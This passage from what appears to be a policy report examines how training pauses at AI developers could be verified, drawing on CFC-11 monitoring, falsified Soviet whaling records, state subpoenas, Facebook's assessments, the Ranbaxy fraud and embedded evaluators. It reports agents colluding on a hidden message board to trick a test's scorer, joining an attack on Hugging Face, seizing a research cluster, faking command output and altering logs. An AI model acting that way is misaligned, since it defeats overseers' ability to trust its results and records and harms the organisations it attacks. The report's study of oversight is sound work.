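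Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012 and then at only about half that rate. They calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25 per cent, which implies earlier emissions of around 52,000 tonnes a year. The violation therefore added a modest amount to much larger emissions that were mostly lawful, and the chemists noticed it because those emissions had been changing slowly and predictably.

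A change in high-altitude winds could also have slowed the decline in CFC-11, but simulations by Montzka and colleagues suggested that this might explain at most half of the apparent increase in emissions. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by 50 per cent, which pointed to a new source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall together with other industrial chemicals. The increase seemed unrelated to past production, so leaks from old products were an unlikely cause, and the team concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

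NOAA's scientists suspected eastern Asia, but their stations were too remote to identify a country. Matt Rigby, who co-authored the first study and described its finding in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*, led the 2019 *Nature* study that narrowed down the source. His team used stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, which are close enough to record plumes of polluted air. They used weather models to trace each plume back along the wind, then calculated which pattern of emissions best explained all the readings. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The team could not locate the rest of the increase because many parts of the world have no suitable station nearby.

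Air measurements could not identify who was using CFC-11, but in 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam manufacturers in several Chinese provinces had admitted using it. Chinese authorities stepped up their inspections. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their earlier level, and a companion study found that emissions from eastern China had fallen too. Measurements from the stations that had exposed the violation also showed that it had largely stopped. But the first paper appeared about six years after the increase began, and it took another year to establish where much of the increase came from.

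### Two sets of whaling records

The International Whaling Commission, created under a 1946 treaty, limited catches and banned the killing of some species. Factory ships, which processed whales at sea, had to carry inspectors, but each ship's own government appointed them. Soviet crews killed protected whales with inspectors aboard, and the Soviet government sent the Commission false figures. It kept the true figures secret and used them for its own planning.

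*Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) estimates that Soviet whalers killed about 534,000 whales in the twentieth century and left about 179,000 of them out of their reports. The gap was widest for humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere, where the Soviet Union reported killing fewer than 3,000 and killed more than 48,000.

The Soviet Union reported more fin whales than its Antarctic fleets had caught, which helped to disguise its catches of other species. A developer could similarly record a forbidden reinforcement learning run as extra time spent running models for customers, and its reported chip-hours would still match the total used.

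There were outward signs in the early 1960s, when humpback catches collapsed at shore stations in Australia and New Zealand and the declared catches could not explain it. But scientists had only rough estimates of how many humpbacks there had been, and a decline in whales did not show who had killed them. In 1972 the Commission began putting foreign observers on the ships, and most of the Antarctic falsification ended. The earlier inspectors had also been able to see everything, but they worked for the government whose catches they were checking.

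The full story came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1993, some 45 years after the deception began, the biologist Alexey Yablokov, President Boris Yeltsin's environmental adviser, told a scientific conference that the official catch figures were false. Biologists who had worked with the whaling fleets supplied the real ones. One of them, Dmitri Tormosov, had preserved thousands of catch records.

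### What a training run leaves outside the data centre

No one has found a signal of frontier training as distinctive as the seismic wave from a nuclear test. Training uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does serving customers. Some CFC-11 emissions were lawful too, but the chemists could subtract them because old foam leaks at a fairly steady rate. The electricity and heat from serving customers would be harder to subtract because demand for an AI model can change by the hour and jump when the developer releases a product.

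The chemists also had years of data from before and after the change, whereas OpenAI's wider September pause lasted eleven days at most. A short pause leaves little time to average out noise, so an outsider needs good records from before the pause and an exact start date. Gorbachev announced his start date, but the two companies did not announce theirs.

CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years, so chemists can still detect emissions that nobody noticed at the time. The nearest equivalent in AI is the trained model, which the developer can keep to itself. If the developer released a surprisingly capable model after a pause, outsiders would be in much the same position as the scientists at the humpback stations. They would have a result that the declared activity doesn't explain, but they couldn't tell when or where the undeclared activity took place.

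The whaling case is a closer parallel. Soviet planners needed true catch figures to run the fleets, so accurate records existed alongside the false ones. A developer that trained in secret would also need to know which jobs were running, what they cost and whether they worked. It would have to keep true records for its own use and false ones for the verifier, and some of its staff would know about both.

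The developer's staff would probably speak out sooner than the Soviet biologists did, because they can change employers and talk to reporters. However, confidentiality agreements may deter them, and whistleblower laws may protect only some of what they say. A disclosure a year later would be too late for a rival that had slowed down in response to a two-week pause, but the prospect of disclosure might still deter the developer from cheating.

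## Subpoenas, statutory powers and court-ordered assessors

A government can order a developer to hand over records without waiting for its staff to come forward, and it can punish the company for hiding or destroying them. Several American states used these powers against OpenAI in 2026. The demands they made public concerned the July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents, but states could use the same procedure to demand the records of a training pause.

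### How a subpoena works

An official can issue an investigative subpoena, which is an order to produce documents and written answers, before suing anyone. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), sent to OpenAI on 20 August, sets out most of the steps.

An investigator first needs a legal basis. Alabama relied on its law against deceptive trade practices, which protects consumers. A developer that falsely announced a pause would have deceived the public, but it could argue that nobody bought anything because of the announcement. A state using a consumer law would have to answer that argument early in its investigation.

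The company must then preserve its records. Alabama told OpenAI not to destroy or lose anything that might be relevant to its requests, and to report any loss immediately. OpenAI also has to say who destroyed any documents that no longer exist, and when, how and why. In American courts, the duty to preserve usually begins once a company can reasonably expect a legal dispute, before any subpoena arrives. A developer that routinely overwrites its job logs every 30 days can lawfully lose them if it has no reason to expect a dispute.

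The demand contained 16 requests and gave OpenAI 25 days to answer. It covered documents under the company's control wherever they were, including those of its subsidiaries. OpenAI had to supply databases in working form, with any software keys needed to read them, so a demand on these terms for a job-scheduler log would produce a searchable copy. Other files had to come with their creation and last-modified dates, which makes crude backdating easier to spot.

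Somebody at OpenAI also had to swear in an affidavit that the search was "diligent, complete, and comprehensive", that the answers were correct, and that the company had falsified nothing and withheld only legally privileged material. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published anything comparable about its pauses. But the affidavit applies only to the questions asked, so a company could answer all 16 requests honestly without disclosing a training run that none of them covered.

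A company may object to parts of a demand on grounds of legal privilege or trade secrecy. Privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers, and Alabama required OpenAI to list every document it withheld on that ground, with its date, author and recipients. A scheduler log does not become privileged because a lawyer has read it. A report that lawyers commissioned on whether a pause had held might well be privileged, although investigators would want it most. Trade secrets get weaker protection, since a judge will normally order their disclosure but limit who may see them. Alabama's affidavit makes no exception for trade secrets, so OpenAI would have to negotiate one or ask a court.

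If the company refuses to comply, the investigator generally has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and the judge may narrow it. A company that disobeys the judge's order is in contempt of court and may face fines that grow each day.

Under Rule 37(e) of the US federal court rules, a judge who finds that a party destroyed electronic records to deprive its opponent of them may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party, which is called an adverse inference. If the party was merely careless, the judge may only repair the harm to the opponent's case. The rule makes it riskier for a developer to destroy records and pretend it never had any, but only if it had a duty to keep them.

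### Delay and unknown targets

A subpoena can take longer than a training pause lasts. Alabama's 25 days would have outlasted both OpenAI's two-week pause and its September pause. Objections and court hearings can add months. Compelled records, like late disclosures by staff, may deter a developer from lying, but a rival cannot use them to check whether training has stopped today.

An investigator also has to describe what it wants. Alabama could define the July intrusion by citing accounts that OpenAI and Hugging Face had published, but an outsider would have no such account of a secret training run. Several of Alabama's requests, such as the one for all materials about the unreleased model involved in the intrusion, might happen to cover records of a pause, but a run on a different model could fall outside all of them.

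The way round this is to ask for everything that ran, as in compute accounting. A useful demand about OpenAI's September pause would cover:

- the scheduler logs for every cluster OpenAI owned or rented, from two weeks before the pause to two weeks after it
- the orders to stop work, with any exemptions
- the dates and sizes of all checkpoints saved in that period
- invoices from cloud suppliers, and contracts under which other companies trained models for OpenAI.

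Exporting a few weeks of logs would probably be less work for OpenAI than meeting Alabama's request for "all Documents" relating to the July break-in, which would involve searching a great many staff messages. OpenAI could still object that the demand for logs is excessive. The investigator could also send a separate subpoena to each cloud supplier and compare the answers. Neither step would help much with a cluster that appears in no log and no known supplier's accounts.

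Alabama's subpoena could also make staff more cautious. It requires OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and hand over the related documents. Those employees would be useful to investigators, but the company has to compile the list, so someone who complained quietly to one manager could be named in a document that senior executives read.

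### California v. OpenAI

In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. His office's press release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), describes a broader inquiry into "cybersecurity incidents and risks", and his remarks there cover model testing and development as well as released products. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* dates his statement to Wednesday, 30 September, and according to the release, he had served the subpoena the day before. OpenAI's wider September pause was therefore still in force when the subpoena arrived, and ended two days later.

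OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information. On 16 November, 48 days after the subpoena, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, in part by misleading the public about its safeguards. It also claims that OpenAI's testing of dangerous models is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community. California alleges that OpenAI trained and tested models without protections it knew they needed, missed signs that agents had escaped, and moved ahead despite evidence that its defences were too weak. The allegations are made "on information and belief", and OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct.

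The part of the case most relevant to a suspension is the argument about what OpenAI handed over.

| | California's account |
|---|---|
| What OpenAI disclosed | That it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing |
| What it produced | Public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders |
| What it withheld | Detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company" |

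If this is accurate, the state used its legal powers and received mostly what OpenAI had already told other people. Messages to outsiders show what a company chose to say, so an investigator checking a claim about training needs internal records that predate that choice.

The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that it refers to cases the company reported, not to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), from a local San Francisco outlet, adds that the state accuses OpenAI of disclosing only 28 of the incidents. On those figures, at least 52 remain undescribed. Because OpenAI gave a total, it can no longer suggest that it has no further incidents to describe. Similarly, if a developer said how many training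 jobs it had paused, investigators could check how many of them it had accounted for.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI developer had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. OpenAI has published more about the July incident than most companies would, but that doesn't answer the complaint about the other incidents. A company may have proper reasons to withhold details, such as protecting the organisations whose systems its agents entered. A judge who saw the subpoena and the correspondence about it could decide whether OpenAI obstructed the inquiry or negotiated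 over an overly broad demand.

California could have just asked a court to enforce its subpoena. By suing, it gained access to discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Discovery covers only matters relevant to the case, and this case is not mainly about the pauses. But California wants an order changing OpenAI's practices, and OpenAI may well respond that it has already changed them, citing the weeks in which it stopped training to improve its defences. If it does, the state could reasonably ask for the logs.

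The financial penalties may matter less than the evidence. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found that both named defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people a statement misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

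No court had ruled on any of this when the state sued. The latest development on record is Bonta's newsletter of 22 November, which announced only that he had filed the case. Reuters covered the newsletter in *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### Other inquiries

In addition to the actions by California and Alabama, a group of 15 states sought answers about the July incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

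At the federal level, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in September. An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating several AI developers. The FTC can demand documents and sworn answers, but like a state, it must go to court if a company refuses. Knowingly lying to the agency or to a Senate investigation about something important is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. That law does not apply to a blog post, but if a federal investigator asked a company about a pause and it knowingly repeated a false claim from its blog, it could be prosecuted.

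### Asking a court to stop training

Florida went further and asked a judge to impose a suspension. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, mainly over harm that the state attributes to ChatGPT. On 28 September he filed a motion for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. Among other things, he asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

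Uthmeier built part of his argument on OpenAI's own warnings. In Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, he calls this a rare request for an injunction that the defendants "have publicly endorsed". The point is good rhetorically but weak legally, because Altman had called for the whole industry to slow down, and a company can favour a rule for everyone without accepting an order against itself. Pusateri replied along these lines, saying OpenAI wanted policies covering "the entire AI industry".

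Pusateri also cited the September pause, saying that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. But OpenAI ended that pause three days after Florida filed the motion and did not disclose this for another three weeks. A judge weighing the need for an emergency order would want to know within hours if a voluntary halt had ended. To ensure this, the court could accept a formal promise from the company in place of an injunction and require sworn notice before any restart.

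The motion faces other obstacles. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out that the consumer law Florida cites provides for injunctions effective "throughout the state", whereas model development happens largely elsewhere. "Developing" a model is also much broader than anything OpenAI said it had paused, and could include writing code or collecting data. The lawsuit had already been delayed by OpenAI's attempt to move it to federal court, which ended when a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, mentioned the request without reporting a ruling.

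In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) argues that American law has never decided who may stop a dangerous AI system. Perez surveyed forty AI laws and policy documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specified how to coordinate the stop, what evidence to preserve and when operation could resume. In an order of June 2026, the president expressly declined to authorise compulsory licensing of new models. State laws require reporting and disclosure, which leaves courts to improvise with consumer law and public nuisance.

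Perez proposes an emergency power to order a halt at the level of infrastructure, including the data centres and cloud services that AI systems run on. He would also give supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop depends. He is concerned mainly with systems already in operation, but both ideas would suit a training suspension. An order addressed to both the developer and its cloud supplier would require two companies to keep records, and they would have different reasons to be careful about what they signed.

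The government-ordered withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 shows how a restart condition can be checked. According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the model's safeguards as the reason for its order. Anthropic trained a classifier to block that method, and access returned worldwide on 1 July. An outsider who knew the method could test whether it still worked. The order was a poor example of due process, since the government disclosed no specific finding and Anthropic disputed that the order had been necessary. But its restart condition was far easier to test than the "more evidence of alignment" that OpenAI required of itself.

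A federal bill introduced in July 2026 is titled the AI Kill Switch Act. Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping an AI system sound like an engineering problem, when the harder task is assigning authority and setting standards of evidence. The same criticism applies to stopping training. OpenAI has built Control Room, but no law gives anyone outside the company the right to use it or read its log.

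### Laws that reach unreleased models

Most AI laws tie duties to the release of a model. A suspension usually concerns an unreleased model that the developer may never release, so these laws apply unevenly to suspensions.

| Law | Reach over training before release | Maximum fine for false statements | Protection for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Limited; stronger for further training of a model already on the market | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU whistleblower directive |
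| California's SB 53 | Covers risks from internal use, but gives no specific power to demand training logs | $1 million per violation | Mainly staff who handle serious safety risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Reporting and transparency duties similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | General state employment law |

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest investigative powers. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider of a general-purpose model (one usable for many tasks) to supply its technical documentation, which covers training time, computing power and energy use, and anything else needed to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code. It can then demand safety measures under Article 93, or restrict, withdraw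 or recall the model. Article 101 lets it fine a provider for ignoring a request or supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

The word "incomplete" matters because it covers the kind of omission that makes a suspension hard to verify. A company with annual turnover of €20 billion could in principle be fined up to €600 million for leaving a relevant job off a list, which would be a stronger deterrent than the American penalties.

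The Commission's powers may not apply to a model that is still in training. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. But a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, which can happen before training ends. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run and continuing through the developer's later work on it. On that reading, the Commission has a good case for asking about new RL training of a model already sold in Europe, but a weaker case for demanding daily records of a future flagship's pretraining. None of the four articles gives it a standing right to inspect a training cluster during a voluntary pause.

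California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, so the law covers some unreleased models. The act forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, except statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

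Whether that prohibition covers a false claim of a pause depends on why the company says it stopped. If OpenAI falsely said it had paused training to comply with its Preparedness Framework, the claim could break the law. A false claim about a pause the framework never required would be harder to prosecute under the same clause, although it might still mislead the public about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The good-faith exception would protect a manager who ordered a halt and sincerely believed that every job had stopped. The maximum fine is far less than a frontier training run costs.

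New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. The act also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, but only from 2028. An audit of a company's safety framework might cover its rules for when to pause, but the auditor would still need the right to choose records from the scheduler's log to learn whether a particular pause happened.

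### Protection for staff who report

An employee can sometimes describe a hidden training run to an investigator who lacks those details. Legal protection for the employee depends on who they are, what they report and whom they tell.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to stop them from reporting. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

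The people best placed to notice a breach of a pause may fall outside that definition. An engineer who keeps a cluster running can see that a supposedly stopped job is still using 2,000 chips, but may have no responsibility for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. Breaking a voluntary promise is not in itself illegal, so to be protected the engineer would have to believe that something else was illegal, perhaps the company's public statement, which is a difficult legal judgment for someone deciding whether to risk a job.

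New York's act has no whistleblower section, but the state's employment law covers workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act and covers contractors and former staff, but an engineer employed in San Francisco probably could not rely on it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect reports nationwide of AI security vulnerabilities and violations.

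These laws mostly protect employees who report to officials, and give much less protection to those who tell a journalist, a rival or the public. A government that wanted to learn of broken pauses could make reporting easier by requiring developers to register each pause, with its scope and dates. A breach would then make the filing false, and any employee who saw one would have a clear violation to report.

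### The assessments of Facebook

Courts and regulators often end a case by ordering a company to pay for regular checks by an outside firm. Such an order could solve several of the problems above, because the assessor would already have access when a suspension began. Facebook's experience shows that such an order may achieve little if the assessor relies on the company's description of itself.

The FTC accused Facebook in 2011 of deceiving users about their privacy. The resulting order, final in 2012, required the company to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC.

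PwC concluded in its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were operating effectively. But Facebook had learned in December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on Facebook users through an outside app. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The public learned the scale of the problem in 2018 from journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee, not from the assessments.

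PwC tested controls and interviewed staff, but the format had it start from management's description of the privacy programme and check whether the listed controls worked as described. The assessment could therefore miss a control that the description left out, or a known failure that management did not raise. In inspection theory's terms, PwC was checking mostly for correctness. Facebook had made a similar mistake with Cambridge Analytica when it accepted a certificate that the data had been deleted.

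An assessment of a training pause could go wrong in the same way. The developer would describe its system for halting jobs, and the assessor would confirm that staff had approved the policy, that the stop command worked in a test, and that the jobs on management's list had ended. Each finding could be correct even if another team's jobs kept running under a different label.

The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 and rewrote the arrangement. The new order requires the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, without relying primarily on management's assertions, and forbids Facebook from misleading the assessor. The FTC also gained the power to approve and remove the assessor, which weakens the company's influence over the firm it pays. Any order about training could sensibly start from those clauses, but it should also give the assessor the scheduler's raw log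 before management supplies its own list of affected jobs.

### Ranbaxy's test results

Facebook's assessors may have received too little information, while the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy gave false records to its regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies that want to sell a generic drug in the United States submit their own test results to the FDA. Its staff review the results and inspect factories, but they do not repeat every test.

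Some of Ranbaxy's submissions concerned stability, meaning whether a drug keeps its quality as it ages. Technicians are supposed to test stored samples at fixed intervals over months. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary later acknowledged that staff had tested some samples on the same day or within a few days of each other, but told the FDA they had followed the proper intervals. They had also kept some samples in a refrigerator without disclosing it, which could make a drug seem more durable. A reviewer who saw only the submitted table would have found the results and dates plausible.

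Dinesh Thakur, a manager at Ranbaxy, investigated the company's data, resigned in 2005 and reported the fraud to the FDA. Even with his help, the government took years to prove it. Ranbaxy hired the consulting firm Parexel to audit its operations, then resisted handing over the audits. In 2008 the Justice Department asked a federal court to enforce its subpoenas for them. A developer that hired consultants through its lawyers to review a suspected breach of a pause could likewise delay investigators by resisting requests for the review.

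In January 2012 Ranbaxy accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce like any other court order. The decree required it to hire outside experts to review its factories and audit drug applications that relied on the factories' data, to withdraw applications containing false information, and to set up an office responsible for data reliability. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, four of them for false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties.

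The decree did not initially cover every Ranbaxy factory. In January 2014, FDA inspectors at the company's plant in Toansa found that staff had retested failed materials until they got acceptable results, and had not reported the failures. The FDA used a clause in the decree to extend it to Toansa, as it had with another plant four months earlier. An order about AI training needs a similar clause, so that a court can quickly add a newly discovered cluster or subsidiary without a new case.

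Thakur received about $48 million from the settlement under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on behalf of a defrauded government and receive a share of the money recovered. He qualified because public health programmes had paid for the drugs. A developer that secretly broke a voluntary pause would not normally have billed the government for the pause, so its staff could expect no such reward. That might change if a government contract required the developer to observe its pauses, because a false invoice under the contract could bring the case within the act.

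## Outside evaluators and employees as sources

Dinesh Thakur could expose Ranbaxy because he worked there and had seen its data. During a training pause, an AI developer's engineers can likewise see whether the training jobs have stopped. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to some of its systems and staff. Some of them can see records that would help verify a pause, though neither company brought them in for that purpose.

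### The access each company granted

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's would have "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with the non-profit METR on 15 October. CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague.

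OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower and give each of its four assessors a separate task, according to the terms thezvi quotes. The last column of the table compares each task with the five claims in a suspension: scope, start, halt, no displacement and restart.

| Assessor | Task and length | What it may see | Publication | Claims it could help test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices; no end date reported | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public | Scope, start, halt, restart; displacement in part |
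| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI; six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, after redaction of confidential material | Halt or restart of a run it happens to study |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run; no length reported | A sample of that run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | After redaction | Start, halt and restart of one run |
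| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, tests, results and safety cases; researchers who can explain them | Nothing about models that stay inside OpenAI | None |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs; no length reported | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Halt and restart of runs it monitors |

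METR is much better placed to verify a suspension at Anthropic than anyone is at OpenAI. Staff who assess Anthropic's risks can probably look up which environments each RL run used on each day, so METR's team could probably use those records to check the summer pause. The team also arrived before the postponed pretraining run was originally due to start, and Anthropic would struggle to hide such a large run from six people who share an office with its researchers.

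They would find it harder to rule out displacement. Six people can't account for every chip-hour unless Anthropic gives them a full list of its clusters and the logs for each, and a risk team may never have needed either. Still, METR may publish on the company's "practices", a term broad enough to cover whether Anthropic kept to a pause.

METR's narrower task at OpenAI may incidentally produce useful evidence. METR will examine what OpenAI describes as its largest RL run to date. This may be the run OpenAI restarted on 28 August, although the company has not said so. If it is, dated checkpoints could show whether the run was already under way when OpenAI put it on hold, which the company's two descriptions left unclear. The checkpoints could not show whether OpenAI moved similar work to another run during the hold.

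Goodfire might know within minutes that a run it was monitoring had stopped or restarted, but its job is mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. As thezvi notes, none of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI could easily add one by giving METR the list of paused jobs and letting it look each one up.

News coverage of these agreements doesn't mention terms for ending them early. No law obliged either company to admit evaluators, so each could presumably ask them to leave. When inspectors left North Korea, they at least took their camera recordings with them, and everyone knew they had gone. An embedded evaluator needs the right to announce immediately that it has lost access, or outsiders could mistake its silence for a clean result.

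The assessors' finances also differ. METR's standard policy is to take no payment from a developer for an independent assessment. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford the policy. Goodfire sells its technology to AI developers. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese report that relays The Information, says that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion earlier in 2026 and that Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025. A suspicious rival would not choose Goodfire to confirm that OpenAI had stopped training, though these ties don't make its technical work wrong.

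### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

METR had already worked inside OpenAI in August, when it and Redwood Research investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher contracted to METR spent six days on site, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of their report. They took no payment, but OpenAI covered the cost of the AI models they used to analyse the data, which they estimated at about $400,000 at list prices.

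OpenAI gave the outside evaluators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity, including their written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated in its own test environment, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a hacking test called ExploitGym. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents most often said they wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

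This was a detailed account of what the agents did and why, and outsiders could not have produced it without the transcripts. But virtually all the team's data came from one week, 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message on an unauthorised board to 12 May and the agents' takeover of an OpenAI research cluster to 19 July, a span of 69 days. The team's agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the company's planned remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and confirming it was not part of their job.

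OpenAI listed delays to its frontier RL runs among its responses to the incident. Three outsiders with relevant expertise were in the building that summer, talking to staff and reading internal records, but under their agreement they had no reason to ask whether those runs had stopped.

The investigators did encounter one claim of a halt. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research prototype, and OpenAI said in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". The investigators could not run the model. They reported OpenAI's statement that its own researchers couldn't either, so the claim still rested on OpenAI's word. To test it, they would have needed the record of who had opened or run the model's files since July.

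The investigators also found gaps in what OpenAI had given them. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out the gaps. There is no sign that OpenAI withheld the transcripts deliberately. Agents on a shared board refer to one another, so a missing transcript can leave traces in the others. An auditor with only one two-day visit would probably not notice a training job missing from a log, because the omission may leave no such traces.

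Some of the records were unreliable. More than 96 transcripts, over 7 per cent of the set, contained faked output, because agents had learned to display one command while running another. These fakes were tests of the trick and were easy to recognise. Agents also altered some logs of their actions, but the investigators did not see them alter the source of the transcripts. An auditor of a training pause usually worries that the company might falsify its logs, but if models can tamper with them too, a log could be wrong even if everyone at the company is honest. METR has since argued that developers should treat the tools that record their models' behaviour as critical to security. Its tests of agent monitoring systems found vulnerabilities at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

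For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, three investigators had six days to examine 1,300 long transcripts. They could not read them all, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's models, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which itself accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity under investigation. A footnote that readers on the forum LessWrong picked out describes one resulting error. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the AI system summarising the transcript failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the omission was deliberate. Anyone who uses AI to check thousands of job labels should probably use another developer's model for at least some of them.

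### Who decides what an evaluator publishes

An evaluator who finds proof that a pause failed must also be able to publish it. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" soon afterwards. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately asking for strict control over publication. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible.

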